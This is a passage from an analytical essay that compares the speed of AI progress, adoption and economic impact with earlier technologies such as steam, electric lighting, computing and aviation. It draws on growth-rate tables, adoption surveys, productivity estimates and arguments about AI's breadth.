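Progress then became much faster. *Seven centuries of energy services*, a separate study of the United Kingdom, found that light in 2000 cost less than one three-thousandth of what it had in 1800. The amount of light a pound could buy therefore grew by at least 4.1% a year, doubling every 17 years or less. According to Our World in Data's *Light at Night*, British lighting produced about a thousand times as much light per unit of energy in 2000 as in 1700. Even if all of that gain came after 1800, efficiency would have grown by only 3.5% a year, so something else, such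 as cheaper energy, must also have lowered the cost.

Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, gathered prices and speeds for 253 computing devices. His unit of speed is roughly that of a person who adds two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiplies them in 80 seconds. Between 1850 and 2006, the cost of a calculation fell by a factor of about seven trillion, so the amount of calculation a dollar could buy grew by about 21% a year.

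Few of those years were close to the average. Until the 1940s, computing improved by around 3% a year, probably not much faster than the economy as a whole. From about 1944, calculations per dollar grew by 45% a year until 1980 and 90% a year afterwards. Nordhaus gives 37% and 64% because he uses logarithmic rates, in which a doubling every year counts as 69%. Comparing his figures with ordinary growth rates would understate how fast computing improved. Coyle and Hampton (2023) find that the cost of computation has kept falling rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

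Nordhaus faced the same problem that METR did when its tasks became too easy. No single test suits both an adding machine and a supercomputer, so he linked a series of tests. The choice of test mattered even over short periods. Over 11 months, performance per dollar for the same 30 machines grew at 46% a year on one commercial benchmark and 27% on another. He thought his series probably understated progress, because each test contained only tasks that computers of its time could do. Many tasks in the later tests were impossible at any price a century earlier.

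### A table of rates

OpenAI measured algorithmic efficiency in image recognition and found that the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every 17 months. The table lists that result and METR's time horizons alongside the older technologies. Where the original data are costs, the table gives the gain as growth in the amount a fixed sum buys.

| Technology and measure | Period | Gain per year | Doubling time | Source |
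|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam engines, work per unit of coal | Engines about 60 years apart | 1.2% | 60 years | *Exponential improvements in steam engines* |
| Steam engines, general improvement | 200 years from 1700 | 1.8% | 38 years | Conffab |
| British lighting, light per pound | 1800–2000 | At least 4.1% | 17 years or less | *Seven centuries of energy services* |
| Solar modules, capacity per dollar | 34 years of data | 11% | 7 years | Farmer and Lafond |
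| Computing, calculations per dollar | 1850–2006 | 21% | 3.6 years | Nordhaus |
| Chips, number of transistors | Moore's law | 41% | 2 years | Farmer and Lafond |
| AI image recognition, training efficiency | Years after 2012 | 63% | 17 months | OpenAI |
| Computing, calculations per dollar | 1980–2006 | 90% | 13 months | Nordhaus |
| DNA sequencing, output per dollar | 13 years of data | 130% | 10 months | Farmer and Lafond |
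| AI, time horizon | 2019–2025 | 230% | 7 months | Kwa and colleagues |
| AI, time horizon | Reported November 2026 | About 900% | 3.6 months | Kinniment and colleagues |

AI's time horizon has by far the shortest doubling time, and the steam engine's is more than 120 times as long. This does not mean that AI is progressing 120 times as fast as steam did, because the rows measure different things. An engine with twice the efficiency does the same work on half the coal, and the coal saved has a price. The longer tasks that a model can finish when its time horizon doubles might be worth a great deal or very little, and nobody has a way to convert coal saved into hours of work completed.

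### Which measure to compare

The pace of early aviation depends on whether we measure range or speed. The first powered aeroplanes, in 1903, flew hundreds of feet at up to about 30 miles an hour. In 1919 an aeroplane crossed the Atlantic nonstop, flying at least 1,600 miles in about 16 hours. If we take 500 feet as the starting distance, range doubled about 14 times in 16 years, or once every 14 months. Speed rose only three- or fourfold, doubling every eight or nine years. Aviation in those years therefore improved about as fast as computing after 1980 if measured by range, but more slowly than solar power has if measured by speed.

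Range is also the closer match to a time horizon, because both measure how far something gets before it fails. AI's time horizon has grown two to four times as fast as the range of early aircraft, which is a much smaller lead than the one over steam.

The AI measure most comparable to the one for steam is algorithmic efficiency. In image recognition, it improved by 63% a year, more than 30 times as fast as the steam engine but more slowly than computing after 1980 or DNA sequencing. Ho and colleagues estimate a sixfold yearly gain for recent language models, which would be faster than everything in the table except the latest time horizons, but that estimate is very uncertain.

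O'Neill and colleagues compare AI with Moore's law. They collect doubling times for AI's technical performance, research and investment, find that several are shorter than two years, and conclude that AI is advancing far faster than traditional technologies. Moore's law is a demanding standard, since only five of Farmer and Lafond's 66 technologies improved faster, four of them in computer hardware and the other DNA sequencing. But money and computation are inputs to AI, so their growth measures effort and is only indirect evidence of results. O'Neill and colleagues also take the seven-month doubling of time horizons to mean that systems become "over three times more capable each year". This treats task length as a measure of capability itself, although, as Lewis argued, no such scale has equal steps.

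### Which years to compare

Computing could rank almost anywhere in the table, depending on the period measured. Its doubling time was about 23 years before the 1940s, 13 months after 1980, and 3.6 years over the whole period from 1850. Comparing AI since 2022 with computing since 1850 matches one technology's fastest phase with another's entire history, including nearly a century of mechanical calculators.

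Technologies normally go through slow phases. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, looked at eleven series of technical data and found 23 periods of progress, which lasted 20 years on average, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 21. For example, the fuel efficiency of farm tractors stopped improving in 1940 and had not started improving again by 1970. If a technology spends half its life on plateaus, its lifetime rate of progress is about half its rate during periods of progress. AI's present run, counted from 2012, is still shorter than the average period of progress, and its rate does not yet include a plateau.

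Changing the end date can affect the measured rate of progress as much as changing the start date. In Nordhaus's figures, as given by HumanProgress, an electric filament bulb produced 2.6 lumens per watt in 1883 and 14.2 in 1990, a gain of 1.6% a year. Extending the series by two years to include a 1992 compact fluorescent lamp, which produced 68.3 lumens per watt, raises the rate to 3.0%. Whether to include that lamp depends on whether the question is about filament bulbs or electric lighting. A trend in AI that starts in 2019 involves a similar choice, because it combines ordinary language models with the reasoning models that followed them.

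People date the start of AI to 1956, when a workshop at Dartmouth College launched it as a field of research, to 2012, when the image-recognition system AlexNet drew attention to neural networks, or to 2022, when ChatGPT was released. METR's measurements do not go back to 1956, but we can roughly estimate the pace since then. If the programs of 1956 could do tasks that take a person one second, reaching 27 hours in late 2026 takes about 17 doublings, or one every four years, which is slower than Moore's law. Starting from a hundredth of a second instead only shortens the doubling time to three years. If AI had the one-second horizon in 2012, the doubling time is ten months, about the same as for DNA sequencing.

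A count that starts in 2022 mostly covers the recent, faster growth. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning made up a sizeable share of compute spending. METR's November report shows no sign of that slowdown yet.

If AI is measured from 2022 because that is when its rapid progress began, computing should be measured from the 1940s and aviation from 1903. When only fast phases are compared, AI's latest doubling time is 3.6 months, against 10 months for DNA sequencing, 13 for computing and 14 for the range of aircraft. AI is still the fastest, by a factor of about three or four.

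Even that factor is uncertain, because rapid improvement tends to be erratic. Farmer and Lafond found that the faster a technology's cost fell, the more the fall varied from year to year. For DNA sequencing, the variation was almost as large as the average fall. The last two years of progress in a fast-moving technology, including AI, are therefore weak evidence of its long-run rate.

### Sudden jumps

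A technology can also be exceptional if it suddenly jumps ahead of its own earlier trend. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) summarises a search by researchers at AI Impacts for such jumps in 38 technological trends, from the height of buildings to the power of explosives. For each new record, the researchers extended the earlier trend as a straight line or an exponential and calculated how many years of progress at the old rate the record represented.

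In roughly the thousand years before nuclear weapons, explosives became about four times as effective by weight, doubling about every 500 years. The first nuclear weapons, in 1945, were about 2,250 times as effective as the best earlier explosives. That was a jump of about 11 doublings, which would have taken more than 5,000 years at the earlier rate.

The researchers found ten events that clearly brought more than a century of progress each, and five more that brought between ten and 100 years. Another 48 departed from the expected trend by at least ten years, but the earlier data were too noisy or sparse to make much of them. Besides nuclear weapons, the ten largest were:

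- the Pyramid of Djoser in Egypt, 62.5 metres tall when the previous record was about 13
- the *Great Eastern*, a steamship that weighed about five times as much as any before it
- the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic, in 1858 and 1866
- the Paris Gun of the First World War, which fired shells 25 miles high when the earlier record was about one mile
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
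- the George Washington Bridge, for the length of its span
- the intercontinental missile, which cut the fastest delivery of a weapon between Moscow and New York from about 14 hours to 24 minutes
- a ceramic that conducts electricity without resistance at above 90 kelvin, when the record had been around 30 a year or so earlier

The size of a jump depends on the curve that the researchers expected progress to follow. Compared with a straight line or an exponential, the *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of its time. But warships had been growing faster than exponentially, and compared with that trend, the ship was only 11 to 13 years ahead.

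Several jumps happened when a faster-improving technology crossed a threshold. Ships held the transatlantic speed record for years while aeroplanes got faster, because no aeroplane could fly that far. If the aeroplane of 1903 had had the range, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships. By the time aeroplanes could cross, in 1919, they were much faster, so the record jumped even though aircraft speed had improved steadily. Four of the ten largest jumps were in the speed of crossing the Atlantic with a message, a passenger or a weapon.

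About a third of the trends had at least one jump of more than a century. The share is probably lower for technology in general, because the researchers chose many trends where they suspected a jump. Jumps were much more common in single features of a product, such as the size of a ship, than in broader measures. Nuclear weapons brought a huge jump in explosive power for their weight, but it is not clear that they made explosions cheaper. Penicillin and Whitney's cotton gin, which people often call revolutionary, produced no clear jump on the measures the researchers tried.

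The two AI trends in the study were smooth. Chess programs improved so steadily that a result four years ahead of trend in 2008 stood out, and AlexNet was only a few years ahead of trend in image recognition. We can apply the same test to the time horizon. At a doubling every seven months, a horizon of one hour in March 2025 would have reached about seven hours by November 2026. METR reported 27 hours, which is 13 months ahead of the old trend if we ignore the change of tasks. This is far too small to be a jump by the standard of AI Impacts, which counts only leads of at least ten years.

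However, that standard is very hard for a fast technology to meet. For AI to be ten years ahead of a trend that doubles every seven months, its horizon would have had to reach about a million hours, or some 500 years of full-time work. The test measures how far a technology departs from its own past trend, so a slow technology can pass with a modest improvement, while AI can fail even when it is improving faster than anything else in the table.

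Changes in the rate of growth are a closer precedent for what AI has done since 2024. Grace counted a fairly sharp change in 15 of the 38 trends, and in 14 of those at least one such change coincided with a jump. The intensity of artificial light rose by about half a percent a year until the 1940s, then by an average of 90% a year for the next 65 years, largely because of lasers. Acceleration of the kind METR reports is therefore common in the history of technology, and at least one much sharper acceleration lasted for decades. None of the older rates in the table has a doubling time as short as 3.6 months, but AI has kept up that pace for less than two years.

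## Comparing how quickly technologies come into use

People who expect AI to change the economy slowly usually cite the long delays before steam power, electricity and computers raised productivity. Those delays had different causes, and perhaps only some of those causes apply to AI.

### Steam, electricity and the computer

Thomas Newcomen built the first practical steam engine in 1712 to pump water out of mines. As Roots of Progress (2024) recounts, factories took more than fifty years to adopt steam widely, and steamships and locomotives arrived only in the early 1800s. Newcomen's engine produced a back-and-forth motion, which suited a pump but could not turn a grindstone. The best way to power a factory with it was to pump water upstream, so the water could drive a wheel on its way down. The engine also burned so much coal that it was economical mainly at coal mines. James Watt's improvements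 saved fuel and produced smooth rotation, but his engine was still too heavy for a locomotive.

The economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated what steam did for British growth. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, found that it contributed little before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a hundred years after Watt's invention, when high-pressure engines had come into use. One reason, according to Kishtainy (2025), in *A New Industrial Revolution?*, the IMF article cited earlier, is that the industries that used steam early were a small fraction of the economy. Crafts's method, growth accounting, takes this into account. In its simplest form:

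contribution to growth = share of the economy × rate of improvement

An industry that makes up 1% of the economy and improves by 10% a year adds only 0.1 percentage points to national growth, so even a fast-improving technology has little effect on national growth until a large part of the economy uses it.

Existing factories were the main reason electricity spread slowly. In 1899, electric light reached 3% of American homes and electric motors supplied under 5% of the mechanical power in factories, according to *The Dynamo & the Computer*, an unsigned summary of a 1990 paper by the economic historian Paul David. Faster, Please's *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that manufacturers' water and steam plants still worked, and replacing them was unprofitable.

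According to History News Network, those plants had several floors built around one huge steam engine, which drove every machine through belts running at the same speed. At first, owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor and kept the belts. Separate motors, which let owners rearrange their factories, became common only in the 1920s. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, found that electric drive saved energy but, more importantly, increased output from the same capital and labour.

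The economist Robert Solow made the delay with computers famous in 1987, when he wrote: "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Firms had bought computers but had not yet reorganised around them. The gains came in the 1990s, as companies used computers and the internet to rearrange their supply chains and find customers. Smith (2026) points out in *What the AI boom is doing for Americans* that the boom was well under way by 1998, when Paul Krugman predicted that the internet would matter no more to the economy than the fax machine.

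Solow's paradox may partly reflect what economists expected of computers. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) measured all three technologies by the same method and found that computing's contribution was already relatively large before 1995. Crafts thought the real puzzle was why economists had expected more from computers sooner.

| Technology | Counted from | Clear productivity gains | Delay | A main cause of delay |
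|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam, Britain | Watt's patent, 1769 | After 1830 | About 60 years | Few industries could use the early engines |
| Electricity, United States | Edison's bulb, 1879 | After 1915 | About 36 years | Old factories still worked |
| Computers, United States | Intel's microprocessor, 1971 | Mid-1990s | About 25 years | Firms had to reorganise |

Each delay was roughly a third shorter than the one before. Another cut of that size would give AI a delay of about 16 years, ending around 2033 if counted from the transformer or 2038 if counted from ChatGPT. Three cases are too few to support a forecast, and the starting points are debatable, since counting steam from Newcomen's engine nearly doubles its delay. But even if AI were spreading faster than any of the three, we would expect only a small effect on productivity four years after ChatGPT.

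AI avoids some of the obstacles that slowed earlier technologies because people can use it on computers and phones they already own. Firms still have to reorganise their work to benefit from it, as they did with electric motors and computers.

### What happened to horses

People on both sides of the argument also cite the horse. Those who expect a slow transition point out that engines at first created work for horses. Railways carried goods over long distances, but horses still had to take them from the station to farms and houses. Roots of Progress quotes the American agricultural census of 1860, which attributed an "extraordinary increase in the number of horses" to the railways. The newsletter's guess is that the transition to AI will take decades.

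Andy Jones draws the opposite lesson in his 2025 essay *Horses*, which Conffab republished. He argues that a machine can improve steadily and then suddenly replace whatever did the work before. Engines improved steadily for two centuries, he writes, and then 90% of the horses in the United States disappeared between 1930 and 1950.

The 90% figure seems to be wrong. According to *Learning (more) from horse employment history*, in 1950 the American horse population was 70% below its peak, and in 1960 it was 85% below. The 1950 population was therefore still 30% of the peak. If it had fallen by 90% since 1930, there would have been three times as many horses in 1930 as at the peak, which is impossible.

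Horse numbers peaked around 1915, then fell by an average of 3.4% a year until 1950 and 6.7% a year in the 1950s. Jones's figure implies a decline of 11% a year. Even in 1940, most American farms had horses or mules and no tractor, and only 5% had a tractor and neither horses nor mules. Replacing horses was quick compared with two centuries of engine-building, but it took about as long as a human working life.

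Progress was also less steady than the slogan suggests. Heavy machines damaged the soil, and steam engines never became light enough for most farm work. Tractors became practical only with the internal combustion engine, which produced more power for its weight. Even a smooth chart of steam engine efficiency would not have shown when tractors would become practical.

Still, the mechanism behind Jones's argument is sound. A farmer has little reason to give up a horse while a tractor costs more for the same work, however fast tractors are improving. Once the tractor is cheaper, each further improvement gives the farmer more reason to switch. Machines become cheaper than workers at some jobs before others, so the speed of replacement depends on how much better a machine must be for the hardest jobs than for the easiest, and on how fast it improves. If the hardest job needs a machine 16 times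 as good as the easiest one does, the machine has to double in performance four times to get from one to the other. That would take about 150 years at the steam engine's rate of one doubling every 38 years, and about 14 months at the latest rate for AI's time horizon, one doubling every 3.6 months. This is only an illustration, because nobody knows how widely human jobs are spread on such a scale, and an AI with a longer time horizon is not necessarily cheaper than a worker.

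Stable employment today is therefore weak evidence that AI won't replace workers later. Someone judging by the number of horses in 1860 would have wrongly expected them to stay in wide use over the following century. But the replacement of horses doesn't show that AI is close to replacing workers, or that it will replace them in every job.

Economists often note that a worker who is worse than a machine at everything still has a comparative advantage, meaning some task at which the gap is smallest. The case of horses weakens this reassurance, because they presumably had a comparative advantage too and it did not keep them employed. Tabarrok (2025) reports in *What About The Horses?* that horses were among the most common objections to his argument that artificial general intelligence would not make human labour worthless.

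Unlike horses, people can learn new work, own machines and vote, and nobody breeds them to meet demand for labour. A comment on *Learning (more) from horse employment history* sets out a simple model in which employment depends on how quickly technology makes workers more productive and how quickly it replaces them. Horses' abilities hardly changed between 1910 and 1960, but in the model people stay employed indefinitely if technology keeps raising their productivity quickly enough. If their productivity grows by 1–2% a year while automation grows by 10% or more, human labour eventually becomes obsolete.

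### The dispute over adoption

The most cited evidence that AI is spreading unusually fast comes from Bick, Blandin and Deming's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024). They surveyed Americans aged 18 to 64, closely following the wording of a 1984 government survey about computers so that the answers would be comparable. The St. Louis Fed's *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* reports that 39.4% used generative AI in August 2024, less than two years after the release of ChatGPT. Only 20% had used a computer in 1984, three years after IBM released its PC.

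Bick and colleagues surveyed an online panel, which might attract people who like technology. But a Pew survey that recruited people by postal address, including some without internet access, found that 27% of adults under 65 had used ChatGPT by February 2024. Bick and colleagues found 29% later that year, so the panel does not seem to have distorted their result much.

Narayanan and Kapoor accept the 40% but think it measures the wrong thing. Most people used AI so rarely that it assisted only 0.5–3.5% of work hours, a range Narayanan's slides show next to the 40%. Assuming a worker gets 25% more done in an assisted hour, this raises labour productivity by 0.125–0.875 percentage points. Narayanan and Kapoor also object to the comparison with PCs because a PC was expensive, while anyone can try a chatbot for free.

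The newsletter AI as Normal Technology criticizes a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. It points out that social networks tend to start slowly because they are of little use until other people join, that Spotify began by invitation only, and that Netflix charged a subscription. After reaching 100 million users, ChatGPT took about another year to reach 200 million. Two months is also too short for people to change how they work.

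The AI Futures Project replies that hours of use are a poor measure of importance. The average person spends only a few minutes a week on Amazon, and an official could get a tariff policy from a chatbot in one sitting. It also expects hours of use to rise quickly, which fits its view that a general system needs little installation and that the boldest users set the pace of adoption.

The two camps use different figures even for doctors. The forecasters cite a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an American Medical Association survey in which most doctors used AI, but often for tasks such as transcribing notes. Only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11% in 2023. The two surveys do not necessarily conflict, because "clinical decisions" may cover much more than diagnosis. But the forecasters'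 argument depends on widespread use in consequential work, and such a broad question doesn't measure how consequential the use is.

### Lining up the curves

A fair comparison of adoption has to match the starting point, the cost and the intensity of use. The table matches these as far as possible for the PC in 1984 and generative AI in 2024, using the combined August and November surveys.

| | Personal computer, 1984 | Generative AI, 2024 |
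|---|---|---|
| Years since launch | 3 from the IBM PC, 7 from the popular models of 1977 | 2 from ChatGPT, 7 from the transformer |
| Adults who used it | 20% | 39% |
| Workers who used it for their jobs | 25% | 27% |
| Adults who used it outside work | 5% | 34% |
| Cost of starting | The price of a computer | Often nothing |
| Share of work hours | No comparable figure | 1–5% |

Bick and colleagues counted from the releases of the IBM PC and ChatGPT, dates they chose partly by asking ChatGPT when each technology's first mass-market product came out. They acknowledge that three popular computers were already on sale in 1977, and starting there makes the PC look slower. But if we count the PC from 1977, we should consider an earlier date for AI too. The transformer of 2017 is the choice least favourable to AI, because it was a research design that nobody could buy. Even with these earlier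 dates, AI has almost twice as many users overall after seven years as the PC did.

AI's lead comes entirely from use outside work, where cost probably matters most. A family in 1984 had to buy a computer, while a family in 2024 needed only a web browser. At work, adoption of the two technologies was about equal, although AI had been available for a year less. Because AI was much cheaper to try, equal adoption might mean that workers expected less benefit from it. This comparison gives little support to Amodei's claim that businesses are adopting AI much faster than any previous technology.

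The objection about intensity is fair but incomplete. The 1984 survey asked whether people used a computer, not for how long. Narayanan and Kapoor have shown that AI assisted few work hours in 2024, but not that computers assisted more at the same stage. They probably did, since many early users were secretaries who may have worked at a keyboard for much of the day, but we have no figure to check this. The estimate for AI is also rough, because the revised study gives 1–5% of work hours, while Narayanan and Kapoor quote a lower range from an earlier version.

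Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* compares ChatGPT with household technologies adopted over the twentieth century. During that period, the time a new technology took to reach 70% of American homes fell from about 40 years to about 17. If the trend had continued to 2022, a technology introduced then would take about eight years to reach 10% of homes and 10.5 years to reach 30%. ChatGPT reached 10% of Americans as weekly users in just under two years and 30% about six months later. Counted from 2017, those times become roughly 7.5 and eight years, which would put AI close to the trend at 10% and still ahead of it at 30%. The comparison is imperfect because it measures people for ChatGPT but households for the earlier technologies, and because ChatGPT is a free website while families had to buy the appliances. Epoch AI also left out technologies that never reached 70% of homes, though it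 found that this made little difference.

### Use in 2026

The St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026) reports that 62% of American adults used generative AI in May 2026, up from 45% in August 2024, and that 45% of workers used it for their jobs, up from 33%. This series starts higher than the original 39%, so measuring growth from 39% would exaggerate it. The internet took about seven years after its commercial opening in 1995 to reach 60% of Americans, roughly twice as long as generative AI.

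Hours have grown more slowly than the AI Futures Project's argument would suggest. The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?* gives figures from the same researchers:

| | Third quarter of 2024 | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who used AI for work in the past week | 28.2% | 39.2% |
| Work hours assisted by AI | 4.1% | 6.3% |
| Work hours saved | 1.6% | 2.2% |

Assisted hours grew by about 28% a year, doubling every 2.8 years. By METR's latest estimate, the time horizon of the best models doubles almost ten times as fast. If users work average hours, about three quarters of the growth in assisted hours came from new users and the rest from heavier use.

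Workers also reported saving no more time per assisted hour in 2026 than in 2024. Dividing the last row by the one above it gives about 23 minutes in 2024 and 21 in 2026. These are people's own guesses, and later adopters may have jobs that suit AI less well. But if better models had led typical workers to hand over tasks that take hours, we would expect the number to have risen.

The St. Louis Fed describes AI adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least one worker in five uses AI, but fewer than 3% of job tasks have a majority of workers using it. Among computer and information research scientists, 87% use it, compared with 17% of medical secretaries. A common measure of how well AI suits each job predicted 61% for medical secretaries, who probably use it less because they handle sensitive records. But 49% of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use it, about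 twice the predicted rate. People who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that learning to use it takes time even when the product is free and needs no installation.

Companies appear to lag behind their employees in adopting AI. Allen (2026) reports in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* that about 18% of American firms had adopted AI at the end of 2025, when about 41% of workers were using it. Some of the gap may arise because the surveys count a firm with three employees as much as one with 30,000. Some of it arises because workers can adopt a chatbot without asking their employer, as the AI Futures Project argues. But a worker acting alone can't redesign the company, and most of the gain from electricity came from redesign.

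What people pay for AI is another measure of how much they value it, and the AI Futures Project considers it the simplest. Epoch AI found that the annual revenue of the major AI companies grew more than tenfold in the roughly two years to mid-2025. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that the companies producing AI models now account for a noticeable fraction of the software industry's output. However, although the number of paying ChatGPT users rose from 6 million to 20 million between January 2024 and April 2025, their share of all users fell from 5.5% to 4%. Rapid revenue growth is therefore good evidence that a minority of people use AI intensely.

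### Effects on output and jobs

AI's largest economic effect so far has come from building it rather than using it. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, Furman (2026) puts spending on American data centres and their equipment at about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of gross domestic product (GDP), already more than the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. Using the Federal Reserve's model of the economy, he estimates that the increase in this spending since mid-2024 had raised GDP by only about 0.3% by the third quarter of 2026.

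Imports explain most of the difference. Spending was 1.3% of GDP above its earlier trend, but about one percentage point of that went to imported equipment, which adds nothing to American output. Rising share prices also made shareholders richer and encouraged them to spend. The total effect is to raise GDP by about 0.6% and lower unemployment by about 0.3 percentage points.

A year earlier, *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported a much more dramatic figure from Furman, who calculated that the American economy would barely have grown in early 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology. Furman left this investment out of the growth figure but did not estimate what else would have changed without it, such as imports and interest rates, so his calculation is a poor guide to how much growth AI caused.

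Neither estimate measures AI's effect on productivity. Furman sees signs of a gain but calls them "debatable and not large". According to Feng (2026), in *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？*, he told a Chinese newspaper in July that AI might have added about half a percentage point in total since 2019. American labour productivity grew by an average of 2.1% a year over that period, or about 14% in all, so AI would account for about one-thirtieth of that growth. He thinks most firms have barely used AI, some have become less productive while they learn to use it, and perhaps 10% have made large gains.

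Other economists disagree about whether even a small gain is visible. In *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, Imas saw signs of one in March 2026, after a large upward revision to the official data. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* cites a measure that removes the effect of working existing staff and machines harder. That measure grew by 0.07% in the year to early 2026, while ordinary labour productivity grew by about 2.5%. Carollo and colleagues think the recent improvement mostly reflects causes older than generative AI. One year of productivity data is too noisy to rule out a small contribution from AI, but a large one should be easier to see.

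In *AI, Productivity, and Work*, Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives and found that measured productivity gains from AI lagged behind the gains the executives perceived. This gap could be the early stage of a delay like the ones for electricity and computing, or the executives could be overestimating what AI does for their companies.

Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, think an explosion in AI capabilities is already happening, but consider annual economic growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10–15 years. They see 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline, which would still be far above the usual rate for a rich country. Amodei's suggestion of 10–20% would require AI to have a larger effect than earlier technologies did, and to have it sooner.

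Effects on employment are also small so far. Carollo and colleagues find some evidence of harm to early-career workers and to workers in a few narrow occupations, but no clear effect on the labour market as a whole. They expect most of the transition to come later. AI may be increasing demand for workers in some jobs. Ilian Mihov, an economist at the business school INSEAD, told Feng that hospitals want more radiologists because AI lets each of them read more scans. Railways similarly increased demand for horses by lowering the cost of the part of the journey that horses did not do. The radiologists' position depends on how much of their work AI still cannot do.

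## Judging whether AI's breadth sets it apart

If AI took over everything a radiologist does, the radiologist could still learn another occupation, as displaced workers have usually done. Some people doubt this would help, because AI might be able to do the new occupation too. If they are right, older technologies are a poor guide to AI's effects, even if we carefully measure how fast those technologies progressed.

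### The argument and its history

The argument has four steps:

1. Each earlier technology took over some human abilities and left others alone.
2. People who lost their work moved to jobs that used the remaining abilities, including jobs that had not existed before.
3. AI companies are trying to match human abilities in general.
4. If they succeed, AI could do the new jobs as well, so past recoveries give little reason to expect another.

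The first two steps fairly summarize the past two centuries, at least for people. The third describes what the companies aim to do, so the argument depends on how far they succeed.

The idea is much older than those companies. I. J. Good, a colleague of the computing pioneer Alan Turing, described an early version in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962). He suggested building a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard, then spending many times as much on one with that of a human baby, or a little more for that of the baby Newton. People would educate this machine and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good expected the robots designed by such machines to be so efficient that they would cause unemployment. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978.

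Three years later, Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses "all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel quote the passage in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026). "All" includes the design of machines, which is why Good called this one the last invention people would need to make. It also includes any new job that consists of thinking.

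OpenAI's 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) differently, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This includes physical work, which Good's definition left out, but the systems only have to outperform humans at "most" work. According to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), the principles OpenAI published in April 2026 focus less on a future AGI and more on the present.

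Amodei begins his version with farming. About 90% of Americans lived on farms 250 years ago, and the figure is now in the low single digits. For a long time, machines made farmers more valuable and raised their wages, because when machines did 90% of a job, farmers could do ten times as much of the other 10%. Farm employment collapsed only once machines did almost everything, and people then moved to factories and later to offices.

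He gives three reasons besides speed to expect something different from AI. The first is what he calls cognitive breadth. Entry-level jobs in finance, consulting and law need similar general abilities, so someone who loses a job in one field could normally move to another, but not if AI disrupts all three at once. AI would also be good at whatever new jobs appeared.

Another reason to think AI differs from earlier technologies is that it seems to advance from the lowest levels of human ability to the highest. In programming, Anthropic's models went from mediocre to strong to very strong. Amodei worries that AI will therefore displace people according to their general ability, which is harder to change than their occupation.

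Amodei also thinks AI companies will close the gaps in what their models can do. A machine that makes widgets may still need someone to load it. If loading is 1% of the effort, the workers can make 100 times as many widgets and all keep their jobs. But AI companies look for whatever their models do badly and train the next model to do it better. Image generators, for example, used to draw hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people thought the weakness was inherent. Amodei says companies fix nearly every such weakness, often within a few months.

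Amodei's point about finance, consulting and law implies a difficult transition, and it requires AI to cover only a group of similar jobs. His point about new jobs implies that the recovery might never come, but for that AI would have to cover nearly everything that people might pay someone to do. Evidence that AI can do office work therefore supports the prediction of a difficult transition much better than the prediction of no recovery.

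### Being used everywhere and doing the work everywhere

Breadth, in this argument, means the share of human activities in which a technology can do the work itself. A general-purpose technology can have little breadth. Electricity reached almost every workplace but did only part of the work. A motor could turn a lathe, but a machinist still decided what to cut and checked the result.

AI's wide use across occupations is also weak evidence of breadth, because most workers who use it may be using it as the machinist used the motor.

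Older machines did gain breadth, but collectively and over decades. The Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) estimate in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* that machines performed 33% of the tasks in American private business in 1950, 55% in 1975, 72% in 2000 and 81% in 2023. The share left to people fell from 67% to 19%, halving about every 40 years. These numbers are rough, because the economists estimated how many tasks firms automated each year by asking ChatGPT's research tool, a step they call "heroic".

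Still, a claim about AI's breadth needs this kind of series. Evidence that AI is broadening faster than earlier machines did would have to show it halving the human share in well under 40 years. Nobody has yet measured this for AI, and the time horizon is not a substitute because it measures the length of tasks, not their variety.

### Why the last few per cent matter

Suppose a machine can do a share f of a job s times as fast as a person, and people do the rest at their old speed. If the job used to take one day, it now takes (1 − f) + f/s days, so

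speed-up = 1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

Computer engineers know this as Amdahl's law. The table shows the speed-up for several values of f and s.

| Share of the work covered | 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast | Unlimited speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |
| 100% | 10 | 100 | No limit |

If the machine does 90% of a day's work, the other 10% still takes a tenth of a day, so the gain is at most tenfold, however fast the machine is. At 99% the limit is a hundredfold, and only at 100% is there no limit. Amodei's examples of farmers and widget-makers follow the same arithmetic.

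Once a machine is much faster than people, extra speed adds little. If it covers 90% of the work, going from 100 times human speed to infinite speed raises the overall speedup from 9.2 times to 10 times. Raising coverage to 99% at 100 times human speed raises the overall speedup to 50 times. A short doubling time on tasks AI already does well is therefore a poor guide to how much faster a whole job or economy will go.

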